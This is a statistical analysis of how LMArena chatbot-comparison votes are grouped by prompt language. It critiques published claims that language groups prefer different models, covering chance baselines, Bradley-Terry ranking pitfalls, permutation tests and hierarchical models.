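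Language families are based on common descent, which is a weak guide to who uses the languages today. The Afro-Asiatic family puts Arabic with Hausa, Somali and Maltese. The Uralic family includes Finnish and Hungarian, whose speakers can't understand each other. English has so many votes that a ranking for the Germanic family is mostly an English ranking and shows little about Danish or Icelandic speakers. A family is a sensible group if speakers of its languages get similar quality from each model or want similar answers. An analyst can check this only for languages with enough votes to be analyzed separately, and those languages have the least need to be merged.

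### Votes and voters

One session can contain many votes, so the 2,565 Chinese votes may come from fewer than 2,565 people. The longest session in the release has 118 votes. A session of that length would make up 4.6% of Khalaf and colleagues' Chinese group, compared with 0.5% of their English group, and would by itself exceed Moondra and colleagues' minimum for a language group.

Repeated voting also makes estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often people who write in Chinese choose the longer of two answers. If every voter casts $m$ votes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, then $n$ votes carry as much information as

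$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With 10 votes per person and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,565 Chinese votes are worth about 916. The real figure is unknown, because the release contains neither $m$ nor a way to estimate $\rho$ across sessions.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI uses to test models, identifies its contributors and shows how much influence one person can have. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) found that 117 of its 128 questions about Colombia ask when a municipality was founded, and they traced all 117 to a single contributor. On LMArena, the votes of an equally persistent person in a small language group would look like a national preference.

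Daepp and Slaughter could avoid the problem because their data, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, had an anonymous identifier for each user. They took at most 20 conversations per person and assigned each person to the language that person used most, so their results are shares of people. An analyst of the LMArena release can at best keep only the first vote of each session, which still counts someone who returns every day once for each day.

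### Who writes in which language

Ma and colleagues' study of Australia shows how poorly languages correspond to national populations. Their data come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT models and people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access. The researchers selected 37,845 conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 that were located in Australia according to the metadata. The detector identified 65 languages. English accounted for 60.7% of conversations, Persian for 11.3%, Chinese for 5.7%, Russian for 4.8%, French for 4.3% and Yoruba for 3.1%.

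Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that chatbots help people in a multilingual country deal with institutions that work in English. That is plausible, but the percentages are a poor measure of who uses chatbots in Australia. Persian has twice the share of Chinese, although Australia has far more Chinese speakers. A few heavy users could produce this, since the study counts conversations and 11.3% is only about 4,300 of them. People in other countries connecting through an Australian server could also produce it. The Yoruba share may include detection errors. The safer conclusion is that "Australians" and "people who write in English" would overlap only in part, and that a Chinese-language group contains people who live in Sydney as well as Shanghai.

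The reverse case, in which speakers of other languages write to chatbots in English, is better documented. The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* (2026) includes a survey of 784 people who said they were fluent in one of five languages. They answered in that language and reported which language they use with AI.

| Survey language | Participants | It is their primary language | They use it with AI | Countries of residence |
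|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 197 | 76% | 96% | 32; South Africa 39%, UK 17% |
| Spanish | 152 | 85% | 64% | 17; Spain 61%, Mexico 9% |
| French | 142 | 64% | 50% | 18; France 51%, Morocco 11% |
| Mandarin | 142 | 49% | 30% | 22; Canada 30%, UK 25% |
| Hindi | 151 | 86% | 13% | 12; India 84%, Japan 3% |

The gap is most striking in the Hindi row, where 86% of participants had Hindi as their primary language but only 13% used it with AI. Most of the rest used English, so grouping votes by prompt language would put most of these participants in the English group. The survey probably exaggerates the effect, because it recruited through Prolific, a research platform that attracts people who are comfortable in English. The Mandarin figure is also weak evidence about China, since more than half of those participants lived in Canada or the UK.

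Smaller studies find the same habit of using English with AI among students and professional writers. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) covers 42 students, most of them from Curaçao and Aruba. They most often preferred Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba) with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), nearly half of the multilingual writers used AI only in English, and 60% of those had never tried another language. When the writers had to produce an announcement in another language, 10 of 36 still began by prompting in English.

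*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, found that 95% of chatbot users write in Italian and 52% also write in English. Among graduates, 56.5% use English, compared with 38.2% of non-graduates. Users often prefer English for work and Italian for personal matters, and some choose English because they think it gets more reliable answers. An Italian group built from prompts would therefore include most of these users but a biased sample of their questions, because many of their work questions, especially those from graduates, would be in the English group.

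Model quality also affects which language users write in. Daepp and Slaughter studied 54,841 regular users of Bing Copilot in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally lower than the estimated share of the population who know the language. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, it was generally higher. Users wrote little in non-English languages for which the average model score was below about 65% on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. Above that level, use rose with the score. The African languages with scores averaged 41% and were almost absent from the conversations.

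This is a correlation, and Daepp and Slaughter don't claim that poor quality drove people to English. Early users in poorer countries may have been students and professionals who already worked in English. Models have also become much better at many languages since 2024. But if people do stop using a language when models handle it badly, the speakers with the worst service are the most likely to be missing from their own language group. Those who know English have moved to the English group, and many of those who don't may have given up. The remaining votes come disproportionately from people who found the answers acceptable, which can also distort any estimate of disparities.

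### One language, many cultures

People who write in the same language may have little else in common. English speakers in the *RealityTest* survey lived in 32 countries, and more of them were in South Africa than in Britain.

Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, review how researchers have used language to represent culture and conclude that it is rarely reliable. They note that a medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who have different health systems, resources and beliefs about illness. Researchers still use language because it is always available, while information about a person's country or health system usually isn't.

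The review draws on work by Daniel Hershcovich and colleagues, who distinguish four things that vary across cultures: the form of the language, shared knowledge, the subjects people talk about and their values. A label of "Spanish" specifies only the form of the language.

A language group can include voters from different countries, which matters whenever the better answer depends on where the reader lives. Bui and colleagues describe a health chatbot for women in India that scored badly on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The test penalised dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish for the American market. An Indian and an American who asked the same question in English could reasonably vote for different answers. If equal numbers of Indians and Americans voted this way, the English group would show a tie.

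Language sometimes coincides with institutions. Bui and colleagues note that the German-speaking countries share an approach to assessing osteoporosis that differs from the American one, so a German label would be informative about that question. But in their survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, views differed by profession even among people who shared a country and a language. They asked whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while doctors and other medical professionals were divided, as were language-technology researchers.

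### Why reweighting is not enough

The language mix on comparison sites differs greatly from that of the world's internet users. Zahra and colleagues compared the languages of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier collection from the team behind Chatbot Arena, with estimates they attribute to the International Telecommunication Union.

| Language | Share of the 600 conversations | Share of internet users |
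|---|---|---|
| English | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 4.8% |

Zahra and colleagues conclude that the Arena ranking reflects the preferences of English-speaking early adopters. The collection contains conversations rather than votes. The gap between the languages people speak and the languages in the sample is too large to be chance, but part of it arises because people don't always write in their own language. A proportionate sample of 600 would include about 29 Hindi speakers. If only 13% of them wrote in Hindi, as in the *RealityTest* survey, there would be about 4 Hindi conversations. The sample had 1, and chance could explain the difference. The same calculation for Chinese gives about 35 conversations, but the sample had 11, so Chinese speakers were probably underrepresented.

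The language mix also varies between parts of the same site. In Khalaf and colleagues' LMArena groups, Polish has almost twice as many votes as Chinese. Their Search Arena groups, from votes between March and May 2025, are English, Russian, Chinese and German, with no Polish group. These differences reflect which communities heard about a site more than they reflect demand for AI in each language.

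A natural remedy is to reweight the votes. Let $p_\ell$ be the share of votes for model A in language $\ell$, and let $w_\ell$ be the share of the target population that uses the language. The reweighted estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \, p_\ell$$

This corrects the balance between languages by giving English less weight and Chinese and Spanish more. But it doesn't change any $p_\ell$, and each $p_\ell$ comes from whoever happened to vote in that language.

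Suppose 61% of Spanish-language voters live in Spain, like the Spanish participants in *RealityTest*, and that model A beats model B in 70% of their votes but only 40% of the votes from other countries. The Spanish-language group then gives A a win rate of 58%. Only about a tenth of native Spanish speakers live in Spain, so with voters in the right proportions the rate would be 43%, and B would be ahead. Raising the weight of Spanish from 1.7% to 7.9% leaves the 58% uncorrected and makes it count more than four times as much in the overall result. The same thing happens if the voters are unusually young, well educated or keen on programming. Reweighting by language works only if, within each language, the people who voted prefer the same models as the people who didn't.

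It also makes small groups very influential. To match the figures in the table, the single Hindi conversation would need about 85 times the weight of an English one. If an enthusiast had written it, that one person would represent 4.8% of the world's internet users.

Weighting the groups also requires choosing target shares. Shares of internet users by language do not match the groups, because they count people by the language they speak rather than the language they type. If Hindi prompts get the full weight of Hindi speakers, the minority who write to chatbots in Hindi represent all of them, and the rest are counted again in the English group. For a claim about the service a model provides, the right weights are the shares of requests it will receive in each language, which a company can measure from its own traffic. For a claim about people, an analyst needs to know traits of the voters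 within each language, such as country, age or education, and to weight by those too.

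## Measuring whether language groups disagree

Two groups of voters with the same preferences will almost never split their votes in the same proportions. The fewer votes each group has, the further apart the results tend to be, and many language groups in the LMArena release are tiny. Any measure of disagreement therefore needs to be compared with the value expected by chance if language made no difference. Khalaf et al. and Moondra et al. together report three measures that suggest strong disagreement. Neither paper contains the chance calculations below, which use only the published counts and standard formulas.

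### Preference reversals

Khalaf and colleagues score each pair of models by how often two randomly drawn language groups prefer opposite models. The draw favours large groups, so a language with 60% of the votes on a pair has a 60% chance of coming up each time. If the languages in which one model is ahead supply a share $s$ of the votes on the pair, the chance of drawing one language from each side is

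$$2s(1-s)$$

These are the five pairs with the highest scores, with the number of votes in each language.

| Pair | Languages that preferred the first model | Languages that preferred the second | Reversal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 | Polish (17), Russian (10), Chinese (5) | English (54) | 0.467 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | Polish (13), Russian (13), Chinese (8) | English (64) | 0.453 |
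| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | English (127) | Polish (30), Chinese (19), Russian (14) | 0.443 |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | English (115) | Polish (28), Russian (11), Chinese (10) | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 30B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polish (20), Chinese (10) | English (64), Russian (8) | 0.415 |

The first pair has 54 votes on one side and 32 on the other, so its score is 2 × 54 × 32 / 86² = 0.467. The same formula reproduces the other four values. The published scores include draws that pick the same language twice, so they don't quite match the published definition, which requires the two groups to be different and would give the first pair a score of 0.85.

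When every language favors one of two models, the score cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.467 is close to the maximum. But the score treats a one-vote majority the same as a large one, and Khalaf and colleagues don't publish the vote counts for each language. For example, English-language voters might have preferred Opus 4 by 30 votes to 24, while Gemini 2.0 Flash led by 10 to 7 in Polish, 6 to 4 in Russian and 3 to 2 in Chinese. The pair would still score 0.467, and the Chinese result would depend on a single vote. Even if 60% of people who write in Chinese preferred Opus 4, a sample of five would show a majority for Gemini 32% of the time.

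Khalaf and colleagues nevertheless write that the non-English groups "substantially" prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash. That may be true, but the score can't show it. (Their text also names the thinking version of Opus 4, while their table lists the ordinary one.)

The score depends only on how the votes divide between the two sides, so the size of the language groups largely determines which pairs reach the top of the list. This table gives the score for each possible division, using each language's average share of the votes.

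| Languages that disagree with all the others | Reversal probability |
|---|---|
| English | 0.42 |
| Polish and Russian | 0.35 |
| Polish and Chinese | 0.32 |
| Russian and Chinese | 0.27 |
| Polish | 0.23 |
| Russian | 0.17 |
| Chinese | 0.13 |

Khalaf and colleagues observe that the largest disagreements are typically between English and the other languages, but their measure would tend to produce that pattern whatever voters thought, because English has about 70% of the votes. This is a serious defect for an analyst worried about small groups. If every Chinese-language voter hated a model that everyone else loved, the pair would score about 0.13, and anyone reading only the top of the list would miss it.

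Suppose that every pair of models were evenly matched in every language. Each group's majority would be a coin toss, and the probability that the English majority prefers one model while the other three majorities all prefer the other would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. The 23 models make 253 pairs, so about 32 pairs would split this way. The English share of the votes varies a little from pair to pair, and the five highest scores would run from roughly 0.45 to 0.47, compared with 0.42 to 0.47 for the published top five.

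The published scores are no higher than chance alone could produce, so they are very weak evidence that the groups disagree. But this doesn't prove that the reversals are accidents. Some pairs surely have a clear favourite in every language, which leaves fewer pairs that chance could reverse.

### Cancelled votes

Moondra and colleagues count how many votes cancel out, where a vote for model A over model B cancels a vote for B over A. They find that 72.28% of the votes with a winner cancel. (In their abstract they write "nearly two-thirds", which understates this figure.) They present the cancellation as a sign that groups have conflicting opinions.

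If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. The published figure therefore means that the more popular model of a pair wins about 64% of the votes on average. Voters with identical preferences can produce that result. If A gives the better answer to 64% of prompts and every voter chooses the better answer each time, 72% of the votes cancel even though no two voters disagree.

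Even more votes would cancel if people voted completely at random. The 52 models make 1,326 pairs, with an average of 67 decisive votes per pair. With that many votes per pair, about 90% of random votes would cancel, and the other 10% would remain because random votes seldom split exactly evenly. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that the site also draws closely matched models more often than others. This further raises the share of votes that cancel.

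Cancellation will fall when it is calculated separately within each language, even if language is irrelevant, because dividing the votes by any variable leaves fewer votes per pair in each group. If identical voters choose the better model 64% of the time, 72% of votes cancel when a pair has a very large number of votes, but only 66% cancel when it has ten, 46% when it has two, and none when it has one.

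### A separate ranking for each language

Moondra and colleagues fitted 388 separate Bradley-Terry rankings. They report that grouping by language makes the scores much more spread out and the rankings much better at predicting votes. They also find that a model's position can change greatly between groups. For example, Grok 4 is third in the pooled ranking but 52nd and last in the ranking for the Afro-Asiatic language family.

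*Spread* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a ranking. In the pooled ranking, it is 277 points, from Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1144 to Magistral at 867. According to the paper's abstract, grouping by language increases the spread by two orders of magnitude. Taken literally, that is about 27,700 points. The odds of the top model beating the bottom one would then be more than 10³⁰ to 1, which no collection of votes could justify.

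A more likely explanation is that many of these scores have no finite value. If a model has won all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so its best-fitting Bradley-Terry score is infinite. More generally, unique finite scores exist only if every way of dividing the models into two sets leaves each set with a model that has beaten one in the other (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*). When this condition fails, software typically stops at some large number that depends on its settings.

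Every model therefore needs at least one win and one loss, with a tie counting as half of each. Suppose a site drew pairs evenly, voters chose at random, and 18% of votes were ties, as in the data that Moondra and colleagues used. About 26 of the 52 models would lack a win or a loss in a group with 50 votes, about nine in a group with 100, and about one in a group with 200. These numbers would be higher if voters had real preferences, because good models would lose less often and bad ones would win less often. The minimum of 50 votes per group is far too low to ensure that every model has both a win and a loss.

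A group's votes can also leave the models split into sets that were never compared with each other, like the two pairs in the Italian creative-writing example. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a rough threshold for randomly drawn pairs. With $n$ models, such splits become a risk when the share of pairs compared at least once is below $\log n / n$. For 52 models, that is about 100 different pairs, and a group with 50 votes can cover at most 50.

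A common way to keep undefeated models from getting infinite scores is to add a small fraction of a win to both models in every pair that voters have compared. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) proves that this gives unique finite scores if and only if a chain of comparisons connects all the models. Without such a chain, the method can't rank the unconnected sets of models against each other. The size of the added fraction also affects the spread of the scores, so a large spread would still be poor evidence that voters agree.

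#### Prediction on the same votes

Moondra and colleagues measure fit by the average probability that a ranking gave the winning model, and by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of that probability. Log loss is much higher for confident mistakes. A ranking that gave the winner a 60% chance scores 0.51, while one that gave it 0.1% scores 6.9. Language rankings did better than the pooled ranking on both measures, but Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it.

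This gives small groups a large advantage. A ranking of 52 models has 51 adjustable scores, because only the differences between scores matter. If 51 votes connect all 52 models without forming a loop, a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce every result with near certainty, even if the voters chose at random. On the next 51 random votes, it would be right about half the time, and its log loss would be very high. The pooled ranking gets almost no such advantage, since it fits the same 51 scores to 108,568 votes.

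Moondra and colleagues do compare language groups with random groups, whose rankings are less spread out and less confident. That comparison would answer most of these objections if the random groups were the same sizes as the language groups, but the paper doesn't report the random groups' sizes. Its other results are consistent with group size affecting the rankings. Rankings for the ten task categories, which are mostly large, look much like the pooled ranking. Rankings for combinations of language and task, which are often very small groups, are especially confident.

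#### Grok 4's fall to last place

Grok 4 was released in July, so it could receive votes for only about the last 16 days of a period of more than three months. Moondra and colleagues don't report how many of its votes were in Afro-Asiatic languages. If there were three, and Grok 4 had a 60% chance of winning each, it would lose all three 6% of the time. A model without a win or a tie gets a score of minus infinity and drops to the bottom of the ranking. With five leading models and up to 25 language families, this could happen by chance in as many as 125 model-family pairs.

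Chance can also easily produce smaller changes in rank. Across language families, each of the five leading models is on average 5 to 14 places away from its pooled rank. In a family with 1,000 votes, each model would appear in about 38 comparisons, giving its score a standard error of roughly 56 points. If Grok 4's score fell by that much while the others stayed the same, it would drop from third place to fourteenth. The models' pooled scores are so close together that a shift of ten places may mean very little.

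#### Two rating scales

The paper also converts points to win rates in two different ways. The main text uses the usual Elo convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, or a win rate of about 0.91. The appendix gives a win rate of 0.73 for the same lead.

| Lead in points | Win rate in the paper's appendix | Win rate on the usual Elo scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
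| 268 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The paper's results suggest that the usual scale is the right one. Moondra and colleagues report that the pooled ranking gave the winner a probability of at least 70% in 10.3% of votes. A 70% win rate requires a lead of 147 points on the usual scale, but 339 points under the appendix's conversion, which is more than the entire spread of the pooled ranking.

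According to the abstract, the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, with win rates of at most 53% against each other. That number comes from a 50-point gap on Arena's website in May 2026, converted with the appendix's formula, so it describes a different set of votes from the 2025 release. In the ranking Moondra and colleagues fitted themselves, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, which gives the first model a win rate of 82% on the usual scale and 66% even on the appendix's. Nor does a win rate of 53% make two models statistically indistinguishable, because an analyst with about 2,200 votes on the pair could usually tell it from 50%.

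### Shuffling the language labels

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for whether two groups have the same win rates. The test doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model, so it also works when preferences are cyclic, such as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

The idea behind the test is simple. Take two random votes on the same pair of models and see whether they agree. If language matters, two votes in the same language should agree more often than two votes in different languages. Let $p$ be model A's win rate among Polish votes and $q$ its win rate among English votes. Then

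$$\text{agreement within languages} - \text{agreement between languages} = (p-q)^2$$

where agreement within languages is the average of the Polish and English figures. If A wins 60% of the Polish votes and 45% of the English ones, the difference is 0.15², or about 2 percentage points. So even a substantial disagreement between languages hardly changes how often voters agree. Moondra and colleagues write that grouping by language increases agreement "massively", which would require enormous differences in win rates.

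Rastogi and colleagues estimate $(p-q)^2$ for each pair of models in a way that averages zero when the groups are identical, whatever their sizes. They add up the estimates, giving more weight to pairs with more votes, and compare the total with what chance would produce:

1. Calculate the total for the real votes.
2. For each pair of models, put the votes from both languages together and deal them out again at random, giving each language as many votes as it had before.
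3. Recalculate the total, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled total is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than, say, 5% of shuffles, chance is a poor explanation.

Shuffling votes within each pair of models is essential because Polish and English voters may have seen different pairs. Shuffling across pairs would make that difference look like a difference in preference. Shuffling within a pair leaves its overall result and the size of each group unchanged, so neither a lopsided pair nor a tiny group can make the groups appear to disagree when they don't.

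In the hypothetical split between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, Gemini won 19 of the 32 votes in Polish, Russian and Chinese (59%), but only 24 of the 54 English votes (44%). Randomly shuffling the language labels would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A pair could therefore rank near the top of the reversal list without convincing evidence that the language groups disagree.

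An analyst can also test any other measure by shuffling the labels. For reversal probability, the analyst records the five highest scores after each shuffle and checks whether the five highest scores with the real labels are unusually high in comparison.

Adding up the evidence across pairs makes the test much more powerful than testing each pair separately. Rastogi and colleagues prove that the number of votes needed per pair falls as the number of models grows, because small differences on many pairs accumulate. The test is therefore better at detecting that two language groups disagree somewhere than at identifying which models they disagree about. Rastogi and colleagues applied a version of the test to sushi rankings and found differences by age, gender and region. They found no significant change in teams' relative performance between two consecutive seasons of four European football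 leagues.

An analyst who wants to identify which pairs of language groups disagree has to account for the number of tests. If language made no difference, 253 tests at the 5% level would still produce about 13 false positives. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of how formatting affects votes on the French site compar:IA, corrects for multiple tests within each family of related questions, and studies of language could do the same.

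A language group can be too small to test, because estimating agreement within a language requires at least two votes on the same pair in that language. Rastogi and colleagues prove that if each group has at most one vote per pair, no test can reliably detect a difference without further assumptions about the win rates. If a language had 50 votes spread uniformly at random over 1,326 pairs, only about one pair would have two votes. Latin has almost no usable data. Polish, Russian and Chinese average 10 to 19 votes per pair in the data that Khalaf and colleagues used, which is plenty for a test that combines all the pairs.

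Passing the test would show that votes differ by language, but differences in the prompts might be the cause. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, prompts in the release almost never recur across pairs of models. An analyst therefore can't hold the prompts constant while changing the language.

### New votes and whole sessions

A shuffle shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Testing on votes held out before any fitting shows whether the difference helps predict votes. To check reversals, the analyst could use half the votes to pick the pairs that most divide the languages, then see whether each language takes the same side in the other half. If all four languages were evenly split on a pair, all four would repeat their sides only one time in 16.

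A fair test of a language's ranking would compare how well three rankings predict new votes in that language: one fitted to the language's own votes, the pooled ranking, and one fitted to an equally large random sample of all votes. If the Polish ranking predicts new Polish votes better than the pooled ranking does, dividing by language is worthwhile. If it outperforms only the random-sample ranking, Polish voters may have distinctive preferences, but there are too few Polish votes for a separate ranking to improve on the pooled one.

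Khalaf and colleagues already hold out 20% of the votes when they evaluate mixtures of models, but not when they measure reversals. With 23 models and all four languages together, evaluating the standard method on the votes that determined the mixture overstated its win rate by about 6 percentage points compared with the held-out votes. The gap would probably be much larger for a single ranking of 52 models from 50 votes.

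Both kinds of test go wrong if they treat one person's votes as independent. Suppose someone casts 118 votes in one Polish session and always prefers short answers. Shuffling individual votes would spread that person's votes across the languages, which makes the observed differences between Polish and English look more significant than they are. A random split would put some of the person's votes in the training data and the rest in the test data, so a ranking could predict the test votes well just by fitting that person's habits.

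A standard way to measure uncertainty is the *bootstrap*, in which an analyst repeats the analysis many times, each time on a new sample of the same size drawn from the data with replacement. *What Wins a Vote?* draws 1,000 samples of individual votes. It would be safer to treat each voter as a unit and draw whole voters, each with all their votes.

In the LMArena release, analysts have to use the session identifier in place of a voter identifier. They can resample sessions and keep each one entirely in either the training or the test data. For the shuffle, it is easier to keep only the first vote of each session, which discards about 30% of the votes. Because some people return in new sessions, the error margins will still be somewhat too narrow.

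### Pulling small groups towards the average

Giving every language its own ranking assumes that Polish votes carry no information about what Czech voters prefer. A single pooled ranking assumes that all languages are the same. A *hierarchical* Bradley-Terry model is a compromise between these extremes. Each model $i$ has a common score $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u_{i\ell}$ for each language $\ell$:

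$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j \mid \ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + (u_{i\ell} - u_{j\ell}), \qquad u_{i\ell} \sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

The last part means the adjustments follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The votes determine $\tau$. If languages hardly differ, $\tau$ is close to zero and every language gets nearly the same ranking. If they differ a lot, $\tau$ is large and the rankings of languages with many votes move well away from the average.

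How far a language moves depends on its number of votes. Suppose $\tau = 0.2$, which means that a typical language would turn an even contest into a split of about 57 to 43. Two models are level in the pooled data, and one of them wins 60% of the votes in some language. If only the votes on this pair counted, the model's estimated win rate in that language would be roughly:

| Result in the language | Raw win rate | Hierarchical estimate |
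|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 57% |
| 600 to 400 | 60% | Just under 60% |

A three-to-two vote barely changes the estimate, which seems right. The statistical model also prevents infinite scores for languages with few votes, provided that the pooled votes connect all the LLMs being compared. In the Italian example, the comparison between o3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick would rely on votes in other languages, and its wide margin of error would show that the Italian votes had contributed little.

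*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a model of this kind for HUMAINE, whose voters stated their age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each attribute has its own set of adjustments and its own $\tau$. The prior on $\tau$ favors small values, with a mean of about 0.08, so it takes evidence to conclude that groups differ. The model also treats a tie as a separate outcome rather than as half a win for each side. A model for prompt language should probably adjust the tie rate for each group too, in case some groups choose "tie" more readily than others.

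A hierarchical model can help even without group labels if the data identify individual voters. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which introduces a set of mental-health questions annotated by clinicians, adds a term for each annotator to a Bradley-Terry model. The model then uses each annotator's choices across all the questions and overfits less than separate models for each question would. LMArena could add a similar term for each voter if it has internal identifiers.

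The model pulls each language's estimate towards the average, which is close to what English-language voters prefer because they cast most of the votes. If a few hundred Hungarian speakers really do have very different preferences, the model will understate the difference. An analyst should therefore publish the range of plausible values for each language along with the estimate, and shouldn't treat a small estimated difference as proof that a small group agrees with everyone else. Adding a level for language families would pull the Czech estimate towards the Polish and Russian ones first, though only held-out votes can show whether that helps.

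### Which findings hold up

The pooled ranking is a poor guide to individual votes. It gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of cases. The ranking fits only a few scores to a large number of votes, so overfitting can't explain much of this result. But it would be a poor guide even if all voters had the same preferences, because two good models often produce answers of similar quality. The cancellation figure describes the votes correctly, but it doesn't measure any effect of language.

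Three other claims by Moondra and colleagues can't be relied on as evidence. Fitting 52 models to very few votes would be expected to produce a huge spread of scores, and could easily explain Grok 4's last place too. The claim about the top 50 models doesn't describe the ranking fitted to the release.

We don't yet know whether language rankings predict votes better, because nobody has published a test on new votes with random groups of matching size. One result in the paper suggests that the differences may be modest. For each language with at least 100 votes, Moondra and colleagues calculated how often the pooled ranking gave the winner at least a 55% chance. English dominates the pooled ranking, so if other languages had strongly conflicting preferences, the ranking should do noticeably better for English than for most small languages. Instead, they found almost no relationship between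 a language's number of votes and how well the pooled ranking did. Its success varied between languages, but some of that variation is noise.

The reversals that Khalaf and colleagues list are also untested. Their finding that taking language groups into account improves the worst-group win rate is stronger, because it comes from held-out votes. But they judge a mixture of models against the opponent that does best against it, and the held-out Chinese votes average only about two per pair. If Gemini 2.5 Pro truly beat each of its 22 rivals 60% of the time, and there were two votes against each, it would have a 98% chance of losing both votes to at least one of them. Spreading the choice over several models averages out these chance losses, so it could raise the measured worst-group win rate even if users of all four languages had identical preferences. Repeating the analysis with shuffled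 language labels would show how much of the improvement depends on language.

The public release has enough votes in its most common languages to detect large differences in model scores between them. The 23 models that Khalaf and colleagues kept have 4,842 Polish votes in total, which would give each model's Polish score a standard error of about 17 points. That is too imprecise to rank the leading models, since only 72 points separate the top ten in the pooled ranking. But a 100-point difference between a model's Polish and English scores would be about five times its standard error.

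## Separating voters' tastes from model quality and task mix

Suppose a test against chance has established that Polish and English votes favour different models, with model A leading on English prompts and model B on Polish ones. Polish speakers may want different things from a chatbot, but at least four other explanations would account for the same gap, and several could be true at once. Termignon and colleagues similarly warn that compar:IA's ranking depends on what people ask, who uses the site and which of them choose to vote.

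| Explanation | What the votes would look like |
|---|---|
| Polish speakers have different tastes, such as a liking for short answers | Polish voters choose the shorter answer more often than English voters do, whichever models wrote it |
| Model A writes worse Polish | A does worse in Polish than in English against most opponents, especially on tasks that need a lot of Polish prose |
| Polish prompts contain different tasks | The gap disappears when the analyst compares votes on the same task |
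| Polish and English voters differ in expertise | The gap is widest on prompts where one answer is wrong and it takes knowledge to notice |
| The vote dates or model pairings differ | The gap disappears when the analyst compares the same two models in the same weeks |

The LMArena release has enough information to check tasks, dates and pairings, and to roughly check expertise, but it is much harder to tell voters' tastes apart from model quality.

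### When only the tasks differ

Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of votes on coding prompts and 40% of votes on writing prompts, in both English and Polish. Suppose also that English speakers mostly ask about code and Polish speakers mostly ask for help with writing.

| Language | Coding votes | Won by A | Writing votes | Won by A | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 420 (70%) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 58% |
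| Polish | 200 | 140 (70%) | 800 | 320 (40%) | 46% |

A wins in English and B wins in Polish, even though the two groups have identical preferences within each task.

An analyst can remove the effect by *standardising*, which means calculating what each group's win rate would be if both had the same mix of tasks. Let $p_{\ell k}$ be A's win rate in language $\ell$ on task $k$, and let $w_k$ be the share of task $k$ in the common mix. Then

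$$\text{standardised win rate in language } \ell = \sum_k w_k\, p_{\ell k}$$

Coding accounts for 800 of the 2,000 votes in the table, so the pooled mix is 40% coding and 60% writing. A's standardised win rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52% in both languages, so standardising removes the gap between them.

With real votes, some of the gap would probably remain. If A had won only 60% of the Polish coding votes and 30% of the Polish writing votes, its raw win rate in Polish would be 36%, which is 22 points below the English figure. Standardising the task mix gives 42% in Polish and 52% in English, so task mix explains 12 of the 22 points and something else must explain the other 10.

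Standardising the task mix suits claims about taste but would be a mistake for the service claim. Someone choosing a model to handle Polish requests should compare models on the tasks that Polish speakers bring, which makes B the better choice in the table.

It is rarely possible to standardise one pair of models at a time. Khalaf and colleagues' data have an average of 19 Polish votes per pair, which would leave about two for each of ten tasks. The alternative is to include the tasks in the Bradley-Terry model, as Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, did for ten models in the LMArena release. They let each model's score depend on which of ten task tags a prompt has. Adding the language adjustment $u_{i\ell}$ from the hierarchical model gives

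$$\theta_i(x,\ell) = \beta_{0i} + x^{\top}\beta_i + u_{i\ell}$$

where $x$ lists the prompt's tags as ones and zeros, and $\beta_i$ contains the effect of each tag on model $i$'s score. If the language adjustments shrink towards zero once the tags are included, the task mix was behind the gap.

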